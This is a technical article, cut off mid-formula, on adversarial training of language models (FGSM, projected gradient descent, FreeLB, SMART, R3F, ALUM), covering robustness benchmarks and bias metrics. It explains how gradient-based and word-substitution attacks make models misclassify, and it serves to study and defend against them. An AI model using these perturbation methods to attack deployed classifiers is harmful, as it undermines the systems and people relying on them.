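# Adversarial training of language models: its effect on robustness, generalisation and social bias

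## How adversarial training works and how its effects are measured

Adversarial training trains machine-learning models on inputs altered to raise the model's error, so that the model learns to answer correctly despite the alteration. Researchers first developed it for image classifiers, which can misclassify a photograph after changes too small for a person to see, and applied it to text in 2016. In language models, it has served two easily confused aims: robustness, which is accuracy on inputs altered or written to make the model fail, and generalisation, which is accuracy on ordinary inputs the model has not seen before. Some researchers also hope that it reduces social bias, meaning systematic differences in a model's outputs or errors linked to attributes such as gender, race or nationality.

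A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token's embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, in a table, and all later computation runs on these vectors. Developers first pre-train the model on a large body of text, typically by having it predict missing or following words. They then fine-tune it on examples of a particular task, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. Both stages lower a loss, a number that shrinks as the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises the loss fastest, and moves the parameters the opposite way.

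### Finding the worst small change

The program can also hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input. That gradient gives the direction in which to alter the input so as to raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used it to build a very cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

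Here x is the input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, L the loss and ∇ₓ L the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient coordinate, so the perturbation δ moves every input coordinate by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that increases the loss.

This simple attack works because many small changes add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by ε can shift the output by ε times m times n, which is large when n is large even if ε is tiny. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. When they trained the same kind of network on a loss that gave equal weight to clean and altered digits, the error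 rate on altered images fell to 17.9%. Error on ordinary digits also fell a little, from 0.94% to 0.84% in one comparison, so the idea that adversarial training might help generalisation dates back to the introduction of the fast attack.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the procedure into the form that most later work uses, a min-max objective:

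min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In this formula, S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, for instance all those that move no coordinate by more than ε. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any perturbation in S can cause on one example. E averages this worst-case loss over the training data. The outer minimum is over the model's parameters, which are chosen to make that average as small as possible.

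Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which takes several small steps where the fast gradient sign method takes one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The superscript t is the step number and α is the step size. If a step takes the input outside the permitted region, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest point inside. The search starts from a random point in that region. When it ends, the program updates the parameters on the altered input as it would on any training example. The search makes training slower, because each step needs another forward and backward pass through the model.

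To test whether the approximation was good enough, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of images and found that it kept reaching nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. These results suggest but do not prove that the approximation is good enough. Networks trained against the one-step fast gradient sign method with a large ε overfitted to that attack and had no resistance to projected gradient descent, so a robustness figure means little unless the reader knows which attack was used to measure it.

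On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, adversarial training lowered a network's accuracy on unaltered photographs from 95.2% to 87.3%. The adversarially trained network was 45.8% accurate under a 20-step attack.

### Why text needed a different route

An image is a grid of numbers, so adding 0.007 to the brightness of a pixel produces another image. Goodfellow and colleagues used changes of about that size to make a large image classifier mislabel a photograph. Tokens can't be changed slightly in this way. A model receives a token as its position in the vocabulary or, equivalently, as a one-hot vector, which contains a single one and zeros everywhere else. A vector with 0.993 in one place and 0.007 in another doesn't correspond to any token.

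When an attacker replaces whole words, the gradient is only a rough guide, so the program has to search through combinations of substitutes. A substitute may also change what the sentence means, in which case the model is trained on the wrong label.

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, left the words alone and perturbed the embeddings. Embeddings are continuous, so the method from images applies again:

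δ = −ε · g / ‖g‖₂

Here g is the gradient, with respect to the embeddings, of the log-probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The minus sign makes the perturbation lower that probability. Dividing by ‖g‖₂, the length of g, means that ε now limits the length of the whole perturbation across the sentence. Coordinates with a larger gradient move further, whereas the fast gradient sign method moves all coordinates by the same amount. A model could make any perturbation of fixed size negligible by learning very large embeddings, so Miyato and colleagues rescaled the embeddings to a standard mean and variance.

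The method was tested on a recurrent network, the usual architecture of the time. Its error rate on IMDB film reviews fell from 7.39% to 6.21%. Replacing the adversarial perturbation with random noise reduced the error only to 7.20%, which suggests that the direction of the perturbation mattered, not just its presence. Adversarial training also changed the word embeddings. In the baseline model "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", presumably because the two words occur in the same grammatical positions, but after adversarial training it was the nineteenth.

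Miyato and colleagues also tried virtual adversarial training, which penalises the change that a perturbation causes in the model's own prediction. It doesn't need correct labels, so it can use unlabelled text. ALUM, a later method, applies it during pre-training. Virtual adversarial training lowered error on IMDB further, to 5.91%. On a smaller set of short review snippets, it raised error from 17.9% to 19.1% when used alone. Miyato and colleagues suspected that the penalty on unlabelled text had outweighed the few labelled examples.

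Miyato and colleagues proposed the technique only as a regulariser, a way of keeping a classifier from overfitting, and no longer as a defence against an attacker, because a perturbed embedding corresponds to no word and someone typing into a system cannot normally reach its embedding layer. It is therefore an open empirical question whether a model trained to withstand changes to embeddings also withstands changes to actual words, and much of the later literature addresses it.

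Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, note that training with embedding perturbations of limited size has generally improved the ordinary accuracy of text models, whereas pixel perturbations have reduced that of image models. When they fine-tuned BERT, a widely used pre-trained model, with plain multi-step adversarial training, it gained 1.2 points on sentiment classification and 0.9 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but lost 3.4 points on a harder test of commonsense. On the commonsense test, the perturbations caused the small classifier on top of the model to make errors but shifted the representations beneath it no more than random noise did. This may explain the loss, since most of the network would have had little to learn from the perturbations.

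### A worked example

Suppose a linear classifier has weights (2, −1), and a one-word text has the embedding (0.5, −0.2) and the correct label +1. The score is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.2) = 1.2. The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−label × score)), is about 0.26, which corresponds to a 77% probability for the correct label.

Now suppose the attacker can move each coordinate by up to 0.3. To lower the score, it moves each one against the sign of its weight, so the worst perturbation is (−0.3, +0.3). The embedding becomes (0.2, 0.1), the score falls to 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and the loss rises to about 0.55. The model still classifies the example correctly, but gives the right answer a probability of only 57%. The score has dropped by 0.9, which is ε multiplied by the sum of the absolute weights, 0.3 × 3. The fast gradient sign method finds the exact worst case for a linear classifier like this one, as Goodfellow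 and colleagues point out, but only an approximation for a deep network.

Random noise is much less damaging. If each coordinate moved by 0.3 in a random direction, the score would be equally likely to be 0.3, 0.9, 1.5 or 2.1, so on average it would not change.

With a step size of 1, one step of ordinary training on the clean embedding moves the weights to about (2.12, −1.05), so both grow in magnitude. One step on the perturbed embedding moves them to about (2.09, −0.96). The second weight shrinks because the second coordinate is only 0.2 in size, and the attacker can reverse its sign by moving it 0.3. Adversarial training teaches the classifier to rely less on evidence that a permitted perturbation can overturn. Similar reasoning is behind the hope that it might also reduce bias. If a model relies on a weak association between, say, a name and an occupation, perturbations might remove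 it. However, the objective does not guarantee this. It contains no term for gender or race, and its inner maximization selects perturbations only by how much they raise the loss.

### Three meanings of "adversarial"

The word "adversarial" describes three practices in this field. One is adversarial training in the strict sense, in which a program computes a perturbation from the model's gradient or searches for word changes that cause errors, then trains the model on the altered examples.

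Generative adversarial training uses a second model, the generator, to make the alterations. The generator learns to produce altered inputs or perturbations that cause the main model to make mistakes, while the main model learns to handle them correctly.

Adversarial debiasing can work without altering the input. A second network is trained to predict a protected attribute, such as the writer's gender, from the main model's internal representations, and the main model is trained to make that prediction fail. Some systems, such as fairBERTs, combine this aim with a generator. When reading claims about fairness, it matters which kind of training was used, because hiding gender from a second network does not necessarily make a model robust to typing errors, or vice versa.

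### Measuring accuracy

GLUE and SQuAD both measure generalisation. GLUE is a collection of English language-understanding tasks, and is among the benchmarks reported most often in papers on adversarial training of language models. Its tasks include classifying the sentiment of a sentence, spotting duplicate questions, and natural language inference, which means deciding whether a statement follows from a given text, contradicts it or does neither. SQuAD tests models on questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and scores their answers by F1, which measures the word overlap between a model's answer and a reference answer.

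Four other test sets have "adversarial" in their name or were built by an adversarial method. ANLI and HellaSwag are fixed collections of hard questions. Adversarial SQuAD and most of AdvGLUE consist of altered inputs.

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) created ANLI, the dataset introduced in *Adversarial NLI*, partly because GLUE had so quickly become too easy for models. They paid people to write inference questions that a current model would get wrong, and had other people check the intended answers. They did this over three rounds, each with a stronger model to beat. ANLI includes training questions as well as test questions, but fine-tuning on the training questions is ordinary training on difficult data, because no program perturbs anything.

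In HellaSwag, a model must choose the sensible continuation of a short passage. A language model generated the wrong endings, and adversarial filtering then replaced those that a classifier could easily recognise as fake with harder ones (*HellaSwag*, 2019). *SWAG* (2018), which introduced HellaSwag's predecessor, reports that the classifiers' accuracy fell from 60% to nearly chance over successive rounds of filtering. The difficulty of such endings depends on the models of the day, and by May 2022 the best model of Wu and colleagues scored 94.9% on HellaSwag.

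Adversarial SQuAD adds, to the paragraph that goes with each SQuAD question, a sentence that seems to answer the question but doesn't. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) introduced this test, which lowered the average F1 of sixteen systems from 75% to 36%.

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduces AdvGLUE, which does something similar on a broader scale. It covers five GLUE tasks and uses 14 methods, including typing errors, synonym swaps, paraphrases and irrelevant additions such as a random web link. About 15% of its 4,978 test items come from human-written sources or expert templates. Some of these come from ANLI and Adversarial SQuAD, so AdvGLUE results are not wholly independent of results on those two sets. ELECTRA, a strong model at the time, averaged 93.2 on GLUE and 41.7 on AdvGLUE.

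When Wang and colleagues built AdvGLUE, they had people check sentences altered automatically by word-level attacks. Around 90% had either changed in meaning or misled the human readers too. Wang and colleagues filtered these out, but researchers who run such attacks without a human check may be counting reasonable answers as failures.

None of the four test sets includes new attacks designed for the model being tested. The automatic alterations in AdvGLUE, for example, fooled versions of BERT and its successor RoBERTa. A higher AdvGLUE score is good evidence that a model can handle those alterations, but weaker evidence that it would withstand an attacker who can study the model itself.

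### Measuring bias

The equalised odds gap measures how much a classifier's true positive rate and false positive rate differ between groups. The true positive rate is the share of real positives that the classifier catches, and the false positive rate is the share of real negatives that it wrongly flags. If a filter for abusive comments flags 5% of harmless comments that mention one religion and 12% of those that mention another, the gap in false positives is seven percentage points. Papers differ in how they combine the two rates into one number, so gaps from different papers are not always comparable. A gap of zero means that the rates are equal across groups, but the classifier may still perform badly on all of them, since a method can close the gap by making more errors on the group that previously had fewer.

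StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs measure bias in the language model itself, before anyone builds a classifier on it. *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) contains nearly 17,000 items on gender, profession, race and religion. Each item has a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and a meaningless option. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", these are "soft", "determined" and "fish". The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotype than to the anti-stereotype, and the ideal is 50. The language modelling score, ideally 100, measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to a meaningful option than to the meaningless one. A combined score multiplies the language modelling score by min(s, 100 − s) / 50, where s is the stereotype score. A model with a language modelling score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 would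 get 90 × 40 / 50 = 72.

*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) contains 1,508 pairs of sentences covering nine kinds of bias. The sentences in a pair attribute the same thing to different groups, such as a female astrophysicist in one and a male astrophysicist in the other, whereas StereoSet keeps the group and varies the attribute. The score is again the percentage of pairs in which the model rates the more stereotyping sentence as more likely, with 50 as the ideal. BERT scored 60.5 and RoBERTa 64.1.

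StereoSet has known defects. Nangia and colleagues, who were introducing a rival dataset called CrowS-Pairs, had five people re-examine 100 items from each. The majority judged 62% of the StereoSet items valid, against 80% of the CrowS-Pairs items. Nangia and colleagues also raised a technical objection that holds regardless of their competing interest. StereoSet compares the probabilities of the words that differ between the two options, so a common word can score higher than a rare one even when no stereotype is involved. CrowS-Pairs is designed to avoid this by scoring only the words that the two sentences share.

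Later work has criticised both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) built on an earlier audit that had listed 22 kinds of flaw across the two sets. One of the StereoSet gender items they removed contrasts a young grandfather with an old one, which tests for age bias rather than gender bias. They also ran the gender portions of both sets on the same group of models. Two measures of the same bias should rank the models similarly, but the rank correlation was only 0.325 and not statistically significant. It rose to 0.667 after they repaired the items and balanced the types of stereotype, since StereoSet leans towards personality traits and CrowS-Pairs towards behaviour. Researchers still use the unrepaired versions. *RobustDebias* (2026) acknowledges the noise in CrowS-Pairs but keeps it because other researchers use it. An improvement on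 only one of these sets is therefore weak evidence that a model has become less biased.

A model that chose its answers at random would get a perfect stereotype score of 50. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) therefore warns that low bias on these test sets need not mean a model is capable or useful. If adversarial training damages a model's grasp of language, its stereotype score may move towards 50 for that reason alone. StereoSet's language modelling score can reveal this damage, but CrowS-Pairs has no equivalent.

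## FreeLB and SMART: perturbing embeddings during fine-tuning

In late 2019, two groups that included Microsoft researchers applied embedding perturbation, previously used on recurrent networks, to BERT and RoBERTa. Training these models takes a lot of computation, and they overfit easily when a task has only a few thousand examples. FreeLB, the first group's method, mainly addresses the amount of computation, while SMART, the second group's, mainly addresses overfitting. Both groups cared more about accuracy on ordinary inputs than about protection from attackers.

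### FreeLB

Projected gradient descent wastes work. At each step of the search, the program runs the model forwards and backwards to get the gradient with respect to the embeddings. The same backward pass can supply the gradient with respect to the model's parameters at almost no extra cost, but the standard procedure only uses the parameter gradient at the final perturbation. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, proposed using the gradients from every step. For each batch of training examples, the program does the following:

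1. It adds a small random perturbation δ₀ to the embeddings X.
2. It runs the model forwards and backwards on the perturbed embeddings, which gives one gradient for the parameters and another for the perturbation.
3. It adds 1/K of the parameter gradient to a running total, where K is the planned number of passes, and leaves the parameters alone for now.
4. It moves the perturbation a distance α along its own gradient. If the perturbation is now longer than ε, the program shortens it to ε.
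5. After K rounds of steps 2 to 4, it updates the parameters once, using the running total.

The model in effect trains on K perturbed copies of each example, hence the full name, "free large-batch" training. The objective is approximately:

min over θ of E [ (1/K) Σₜ max over δₜ in Iₜ of L(θ, X + δₜ, y) ], with t running from 0 to K − 1

Here Iₜ is the region the search can reach in t steps, meaning all points within αt of the random start and within ε of the original embeddings. At t = 0 this region is a single point, so the first copy is perturbed only by random noise. Zhu and colleagues set K to 2 on the four largest GLUE tasks and to 3 on four smaller ones. With K = 2, half of every update therefore comes from that first copy.

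Ordinary projected gradient descent with K steps needs K passes to find the perturbation and one more to train on it. FreeLB needs K passes in total, only one fewer, but it trains on K points instead of one. It is "free" only compared with projected gradient descent, since fine-tuning without perturbations takes a single pass per update, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the overhead is still significant. *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?* (2021) explains that more steps produce harder examples and so more robustness, but that most language researchers have used embedding perturbations as a regulariser, with only one or a few steps.

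RoBERTa's fine-tuning uses dropout, which switches off a random part of the network on each pass. If the selection changes at every step, FreeLB computes each perturbation for one network and applies it to another. Zhu and colleagues therefore kept the selection fixed across the K passes. On RTE, an inference task with about 2,500 training examples, RoBERTa scored 85.6 without FreeLB, 87.1 with FreeLB and changing dropout, and 88.1 with FreeLB and fixed dropout.

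FreeLB raised the overall GLUE score of BERT-base, the smaller standard version of BERT, from 78.3 to 79.4. It raised the score of RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8, using an ensemble of seven models per task. These scores are now of historical interest. RoBERTa had passed GLUE's human baseline of 87.1 even without FreeLB.

The gains were largest on small tasks. Single models trained with FreeLB beat RoBERTa's published results by 3.1 points on CoLA, which has 8,500 training examples and tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. On MNLI, an inference task with 393,000 training examples, they gained only 0.4. Ordinary projected gradient descent achieved a good part of these gains. In the five-run medians in *FreeLB*, it scored 69.7 on CoLA, compared with 68.0 for published RoBERTa and 71.1 for FreeLB, and on MNLI it trailed FreeLB by less than 0.1 points.

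FreeLB brought modest improvements on commonsense and science questions. Accuracy on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, rose from 84.1% to 84.8% on the easy part and from 64.4% to 65.4% on the hard part. On CommonsenseQA's development set, the labelled examples used to tune and compare models, FreeLB beat Zhu and colleagues' own RoBERTa baseline by 1.25 points, but beat the stronger published RoBERTa baseline by only 0.4 points. On the test set, the published baseline scored 72.1% and FreeLB scored 72.2%, both as single models.

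Zhu and colleagues also tested whether FreeLB made the models more robust in embedding space. They took examples that all the models classified correctly and searched for the worst nearby perturbation with 2,000 steps of projected gradient descent. On CoLA, the median rise in loss was 0.00061 for ordinary RoBERTa and 0.00014 for RoBERTa trained with FreeLB. The test did not change any words. A later section covers FreeLB's results against word substitutions.

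### SMART

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019) designed *SMART* to address a different problem, which they called aggressive fine-tuning. A model with hundreds of millions of parameters can fit a few thousand examples almost perfectly while losing general knowledge from pre-training. SMART adds two penalties to discourage this. One limits how much the model's predictions change when the input changes slightly, and the other limits how much they change from one update to the next.

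The smoothness penalty is part of this objective:

F(θ) = L(θ) + λ · average over examples of [ max over x̃ within ε of x of D(f(x̃), f(x)) ]

L is the usual loss on unaltered inputs, f(x) is the model's predicted distribution over answers, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. D is the symmetric KL divergence. The ordinary KL divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ p log(p/q), measures how far a distribution Q departs from a distribution P, but its value changes if P and Q swap places. SMART adds the two versions together:

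D(P, Q) = KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)

Suppose the model gives two possible answers probabilities of 90% and 10%. If a perturbation shifts them to 85% and 15%, the divergence is about 0.02. If it shifts them to 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.54, so a shift six times as large incurs a penalty over twenty times as large.

This penalty makes SMART a form of virtual adversarial training. FreeLB penalises the model for being wrong on a perturbed input, while SMART penalises it only for changing its prediction. If the model rightly gives an uncertain prediction on an ambiguous example, SMART adds no penalty as long as that prediction stays the same. This may be related to Jiang and colleagues' error analysis, in which SMART helped most on MNLI examples whose annotators disagreed. ALUM, covered in the next section, uses the same kind of penalty in pre-training.

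To find x̃, SMART starts from a tiny random displacement, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at x itself. It then takes one gradient step and projects the result so that no coordinate differs from the original by more than ε, which is 0.00001. FreeLB instead limits the total length of the perturbation, typically to about 0.2. RoBERTa-large represents each token by 1,024 numbers, so for a 50-token sentence this is roughly 0.0009 per coordinate, nearly ninety times SMART's limit.

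The second penalty is the Bregman proximal term. Each update looks for parameters that lower F without moving the predictions far from those of an earlier version of the model:

θₜ₊₁ = argmin over θ of [ F(θ) + μ · average over examples of D(f(x; θ), f(x; θ̃ₜ)) ]

The weight μ is 1 in the experiments. The comparison model θ̃ₜ is a running average of recent parameters:

θ̃ₜ = (1 − β)θₜ + βθ̃ₜ₋₁

Jiang and colleagues set β to 0.99 early in training and 0.999 afterwards, so the average changes slowly. The averaging is needed because they took only one optimisation step per update. If the term compared the model with its own current parameters, its value and gradient would both be zero at the start of each step, and it would have no effect except through the randomness of dropout. The term constrains the model's predictions without directly limiting how far the parameters move, and it contains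 no perturbation.

SMART raised BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI from 84.5% to 85.6% and on RTE from 63.5% to 71.2%. With RoBERTa-large, it beat FreeLB's published development scores on six of eight GLUE tasks, while FreeLB scored higher on CoLA and on a duplicate-question task. Jiang and colleagues also combined SMART with multi-task training, in which one model learns several tasks together. The combination, partly using ensembles, scored 89.9 on GLUE in December 2019, just above the 89.7 of T5, a model with about thirty times as many parameters. SMART was only partly responsible for that score. On RTE with BERT-base, multi-task training alone reached 79.1%, SMART alone 71.2%, and the two together 81.2%.

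Jiang and colleagues used ANLI to test robustness. RoBERTa answered 51.9% of the test questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning on ANLI's training questions, and 56.9% after fine-tuning on them with SMART. Since ANLI is a fixed set of questions, this improvement is better evidence of generalisation than of resistance to attack.

Wu and colleagues later tested both methods with BERT-base on a wider range of tasks, with less encouraging results. FreeLB and SMART each added more than a point on MNLI. On five other tasks, covering named entities, dialogue, commonsense and reading comprehension, FreeLB improved the average by 0.1 and SMART lowered it by 0.1. Both lost at least two points on RACE, a reading comprehension test. FreeLB was also sensitive to step size, scoring 36.6 on HellaSwag with one setting and 39.8 with another.

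### What each part of SMART contributes

Jiang and colleagues retrained BERT-base, removing one of SMART's two penalties at a time. The figures are F1 scores for MRPC, a paraphrase task with 3,700 training examples, and accuracies for the other tasks.

| Training | MNLI | QNLI | SST-2 | MRPC | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.5 | 91.1 | 92.9 | 89.0 | 63.5 |
| Bregman term only | 84.8 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 90.8 | 70.8 |
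| Smoothness penalty only | 85.4 | 91.6 | 92.9 | 91.2 | 71.2 |
| Both (SMART) | 85.6 | 91.7 | 93.0 | 91.3 | 71.2 |

Jiang and colleagues concluded that the smoothness penalty and the Bregman term complement each other. This is roughly right on MNLI, where the penalty alone gains 0.9 points, the Bregman term alone 0.3, and both together 1.1. On the small tasks they look more like substitutes. On RTE, the penalty alone produces the whole 7.7-point gain, and the Bregman term alone produces 7.3 points.

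So a method without adversarial perturbation achieved nearly all of SMART's largest improvement. Perhaps fine-tuning on small tasks needs some restraint, and an adversarial penalty is only one way to provide it. The ablation can't rule out another explanation, that the baseline had less favourable training settings.

### Random noise instead of a computed perturbation

FreeLB and SMART spend most of their extra computation on finding a harmful direction. At first, researchers had good reason to think this was necessary. *Gradient-Based Adversarial Training on Transformer Networks for Detecting Check-Worthy Factual Claims* (2020), for example, applied adversarial perturbations to BERT because earlier work had found random noise to be a far weaker regulariser. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, challenged this view with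 a method called R3F. It keeps SMART's symmetric KL divergence but drops both the search and the Bregman term:

L(θ) + λ · D(f(x), f(x + z))

Here z is random noise from a normal or uniform distribution, with a scale of 0.00001, the same as SMART's limit. R3F never computes a gradient with respect to the input, and needs two forward passes and one backward pass per update. Aghajanyan and colleagues count a backward pass as two forward passes, so R3F takes 4 units of compute, compared with 3 for ordinary fine-tuning and 6 for SMART with one search step. They count one more pass for FreeLB than its algorithm uses. Without the extra pass, FreeLB takes 6 units with K = 2 and 9 with K = 3.

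Aghajanyan and colleagues report that R3F matches or exceeds FreeLB and SMART on most tasks. However, their main comparison is between the best of ten R3F runs and FreeLB's published medians of five runs. The table below uses only medians, taken from Zhu and colleagues for FreeLB and from Aghajanyan and colleagues for the other rows. All the models are versions of RoBERTa-large, scored on the development sets.

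| Method | Cost per update | MNLI | QQP | QNLI | SST-2 | CoLA | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3 | 90.2 | 91.9 | 92.1 | 96.4 | 66.2 | 86.6 |
| Ordinary, better settings | 3 | 90.8 | 92.1 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 68.4 | 87.4 |
| FreeLB | 6–9 | 90.6 | 92.6 | 95.0 | 96.8 | 71.1 | 88.1 |
| SMART | 6 | 90.9 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 96.6 | 69.4 | 89.5 |
| R3F | 4 | 91.1 | 92.1 | 95.1 | 96.2 | 70.6 | 88.4 |

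By median score, R3F beats FreeLB on three of the six tasks and loses on the other three. It beats SMART on four and loses on SST-2 and RTE. The comparison may understate SMART's performance, since its median on MRPC was 83.9 in these runs, while Jiang and colleagues had reported 89.2. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) nevertheless treats R3F as the best of the three and leaves FreeLB and SMART out of its baselines. The medians support the weaker claim that R3F does about as well with less computation.

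The "better settings" in the second row of the table are longer training and a correction to the optimiser. With these alone, RoBERTa did slightly better on MNLI than it did with FreeLB. Some of the early gains reported for adversarial training may therefore have come from comparison with under-trained baselines, though all three special methods keep a clear lead on CoLA and QNLI.

Aghajanyan and colleagues attribute R3F's success to reducing representational collapse, the loss of generally useful information from a model's internal representations during fine-tuning. To measure this loss, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on film-review sentiment, froze it, and trained a single linear layer on top for each of six other GLUE tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning did worst, SMART did better, and on every task either R3F or a variant with an extra constraint on the final layer did best. This fits SMART's ablation,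 in which holding the model's predictions near their recent values produced almost all of SMART's gain on RTE.

R3F needs little extra computation, which also made it practical for tasks where the model writes text. On summaries of Reddit posts, it raised the ROUGE-1 score of BART, a Facebook model trained for such tasks, from 24.2 to 30.3. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap with a reference summary.

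Other evidence suggests that the direction of the perturbation does matter, at least sometimes. Wu and colleagues trained BERT-base with random and with adversarial perturbations under otherwise matched conditions. On MNLI, the model scored 84.3 with no perturbation, 84.1 with random noise and 85.2 with adversarial perturbations. On a dialogue task, it scored 63.0, 63.6 and 64.0, but differences this small are hard to distinguish from chance. On a commonsense task, it scored 64.9 with either kind of perturbation, slightly below the 65.2 of ordinary training. For chat models, *Vaccine* (2024) also found that computed perturbations worked better than random ones. A later section covers random noise in that setting.

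Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, give a geometric reason to expect computed perturbations to work better than random ones. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction, including the gradient. Small random noise therefore has little effect on average, as in the earlier worked example. This is consistent with the MNLI result of Wu and colleagues, who measured the model's error on the perturbed inputs. R3F is different because its penalty counts changes in the prediction in either direction, so the effects of random noise do not cancel out.

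The noise in R3F may be too small to explain its results. For a two-class model, the penalty for a small shift z is approximately p(1 − p)(g · z)², where p is the probability of one class and g is the gradient of the model's score with respect to the embeddings. For random noise with standard deviation σ, this averages p(1 − p)σ²‖g‖². With σ = 0.00001, p = 0.5 and a steep gradient of length 100, the average penalty is 0.00000025, which is negligible beside an ordinary training loss. A worst-case perturbation that can move each coordinate by up to σ moves them all in whichever direction increases the penalty, and for a 50-token sentence this can make the penalty tens of thousands of times larger.

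Dropout is a possible explanation. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained with a dropout rate of 0.1 and do not report whether the clean and noisy passes switched off the same parts of the network. If the passes switched off different parts, their predictions would differ too, and R3F would mainly have taught the model to give consistent answers under dropout. Comparing SMART's smoothness penalty with R3F, using identical dropout and no Bregman term, would help to separate these explanations, but neither group did this.

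R3F is therefore strong evidence that fine-tuning can achieve most of these GLUE gains without computing a worst-case direction, but weaker evidence that random noise and adversarial perturbations do the same thing. Most of the gain most likely comes from generally limiting how much the model's predictions and representations change, with the adversarial direction adding something on certain tasks, such as MNLI. The comparison between R3F and the adversarial methods measured accuracy on ordinary inputs, so it doesn't show whether direction matters for robustness.

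### Use in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers often compare new defences with FreeLB as a standard defence, although Zhu and colleagues set security aside when they designed it in 2019 and tuned it for accuracy on GLUE. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) uses it as a robustness baseline, alongside ordinary projected gradient descent and several later methods. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) also uses it as a baseline, with three inner steps and the original settings.

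Cohen and colleagues apply the idea to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a common way to adapt large models by training only a small set of parameters. Their method perturbs embeddings much as FreeLB and SMART do. One variant edits characters instead, and another uses a language model to reword the text. They report that adversarial training helps parameter-efficient methods considerably more than full fine-tuning when training data is scarce and the test text is noisy.

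The extra computation FreeLB requires can still be a reason not to use it. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition entry for a task on separating the logic of an argument from its content. With the smaller of two base models, a version of the system with FreeLB and a version with a KL penalty instead both scored 57.53. The two versions also differed in other components, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of FreeLB. When the team moved to the larger model, they dropped FreeLB and kept the KL penalty because it required less computation to train.

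## ALUM: adversarial training during pre-training

FreeLB and SMART perturb embeddings only during fine-tuning, when a model has already learnt most of what it knows about language. In *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) introduced ALUM, which applies the perturbations during pre-training. It adds an adversarial penalty while the model learns to fill in missing words in unlabelled text. They reported that ALUM improved both generalisation and robustness, although work on images had often found that adversarial training improves one at the expense of the other.

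### The objective and the algorithm

ALUM adds one term to the ordinary loss:

min over θ of E [ l(f(x; θ), y) + α · max over δ of l(f(x + δ; θ), f(x; θ)) ]

x stands for the embeddings of a piece of text, f(x; θ) for the probabilities the model predicts, and y for the correct answer. The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second is a virtual adversarial penalty like SMART's, weighted by α.

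For each training example, the program does the following:

1. It draws a random perturbation δ from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. It runs the model on the clean and the perturbed embeddings, and computes the gradient of the penalty with respect to δ.
3. It adds η times this gradient to δ, where η is the step size.
4. It cuts back to ε any coordinate of δ that is now larger than ε in size. The program carries out steps 2 to 4 K times.
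5. It computes the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the model's parameters, and adds α times the gradient of the penalty at the final δ.
6. It moves the parameters a small distance against this combined gradient.

Liu and colleagues set K to 1, η to 0.001, and both σ and ε to 0.00001. They set α to 10 in pre-training and to 1 in fine-tuning.

Even with K = 1, each update needs two more forward passes and one more backward pass than ordinary training. To limit the extra computation, Liu and colleagues first train the model in the ordinary way and add the penalty later. They dropped SMART's Bregman term because they found that this schedule made it largely unnecessary.

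### Why the search starts from noise

Virtual adversarial training was five years old by then. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, first proposed it, for images. The same group gave a fuller account two years later, and Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, explain why the search cannot begin at the clean input. As with SMART, the divergence D and its gradient are both zero there. Close to that point, however,

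D(δ) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ, so the gradient is approximately Hδ

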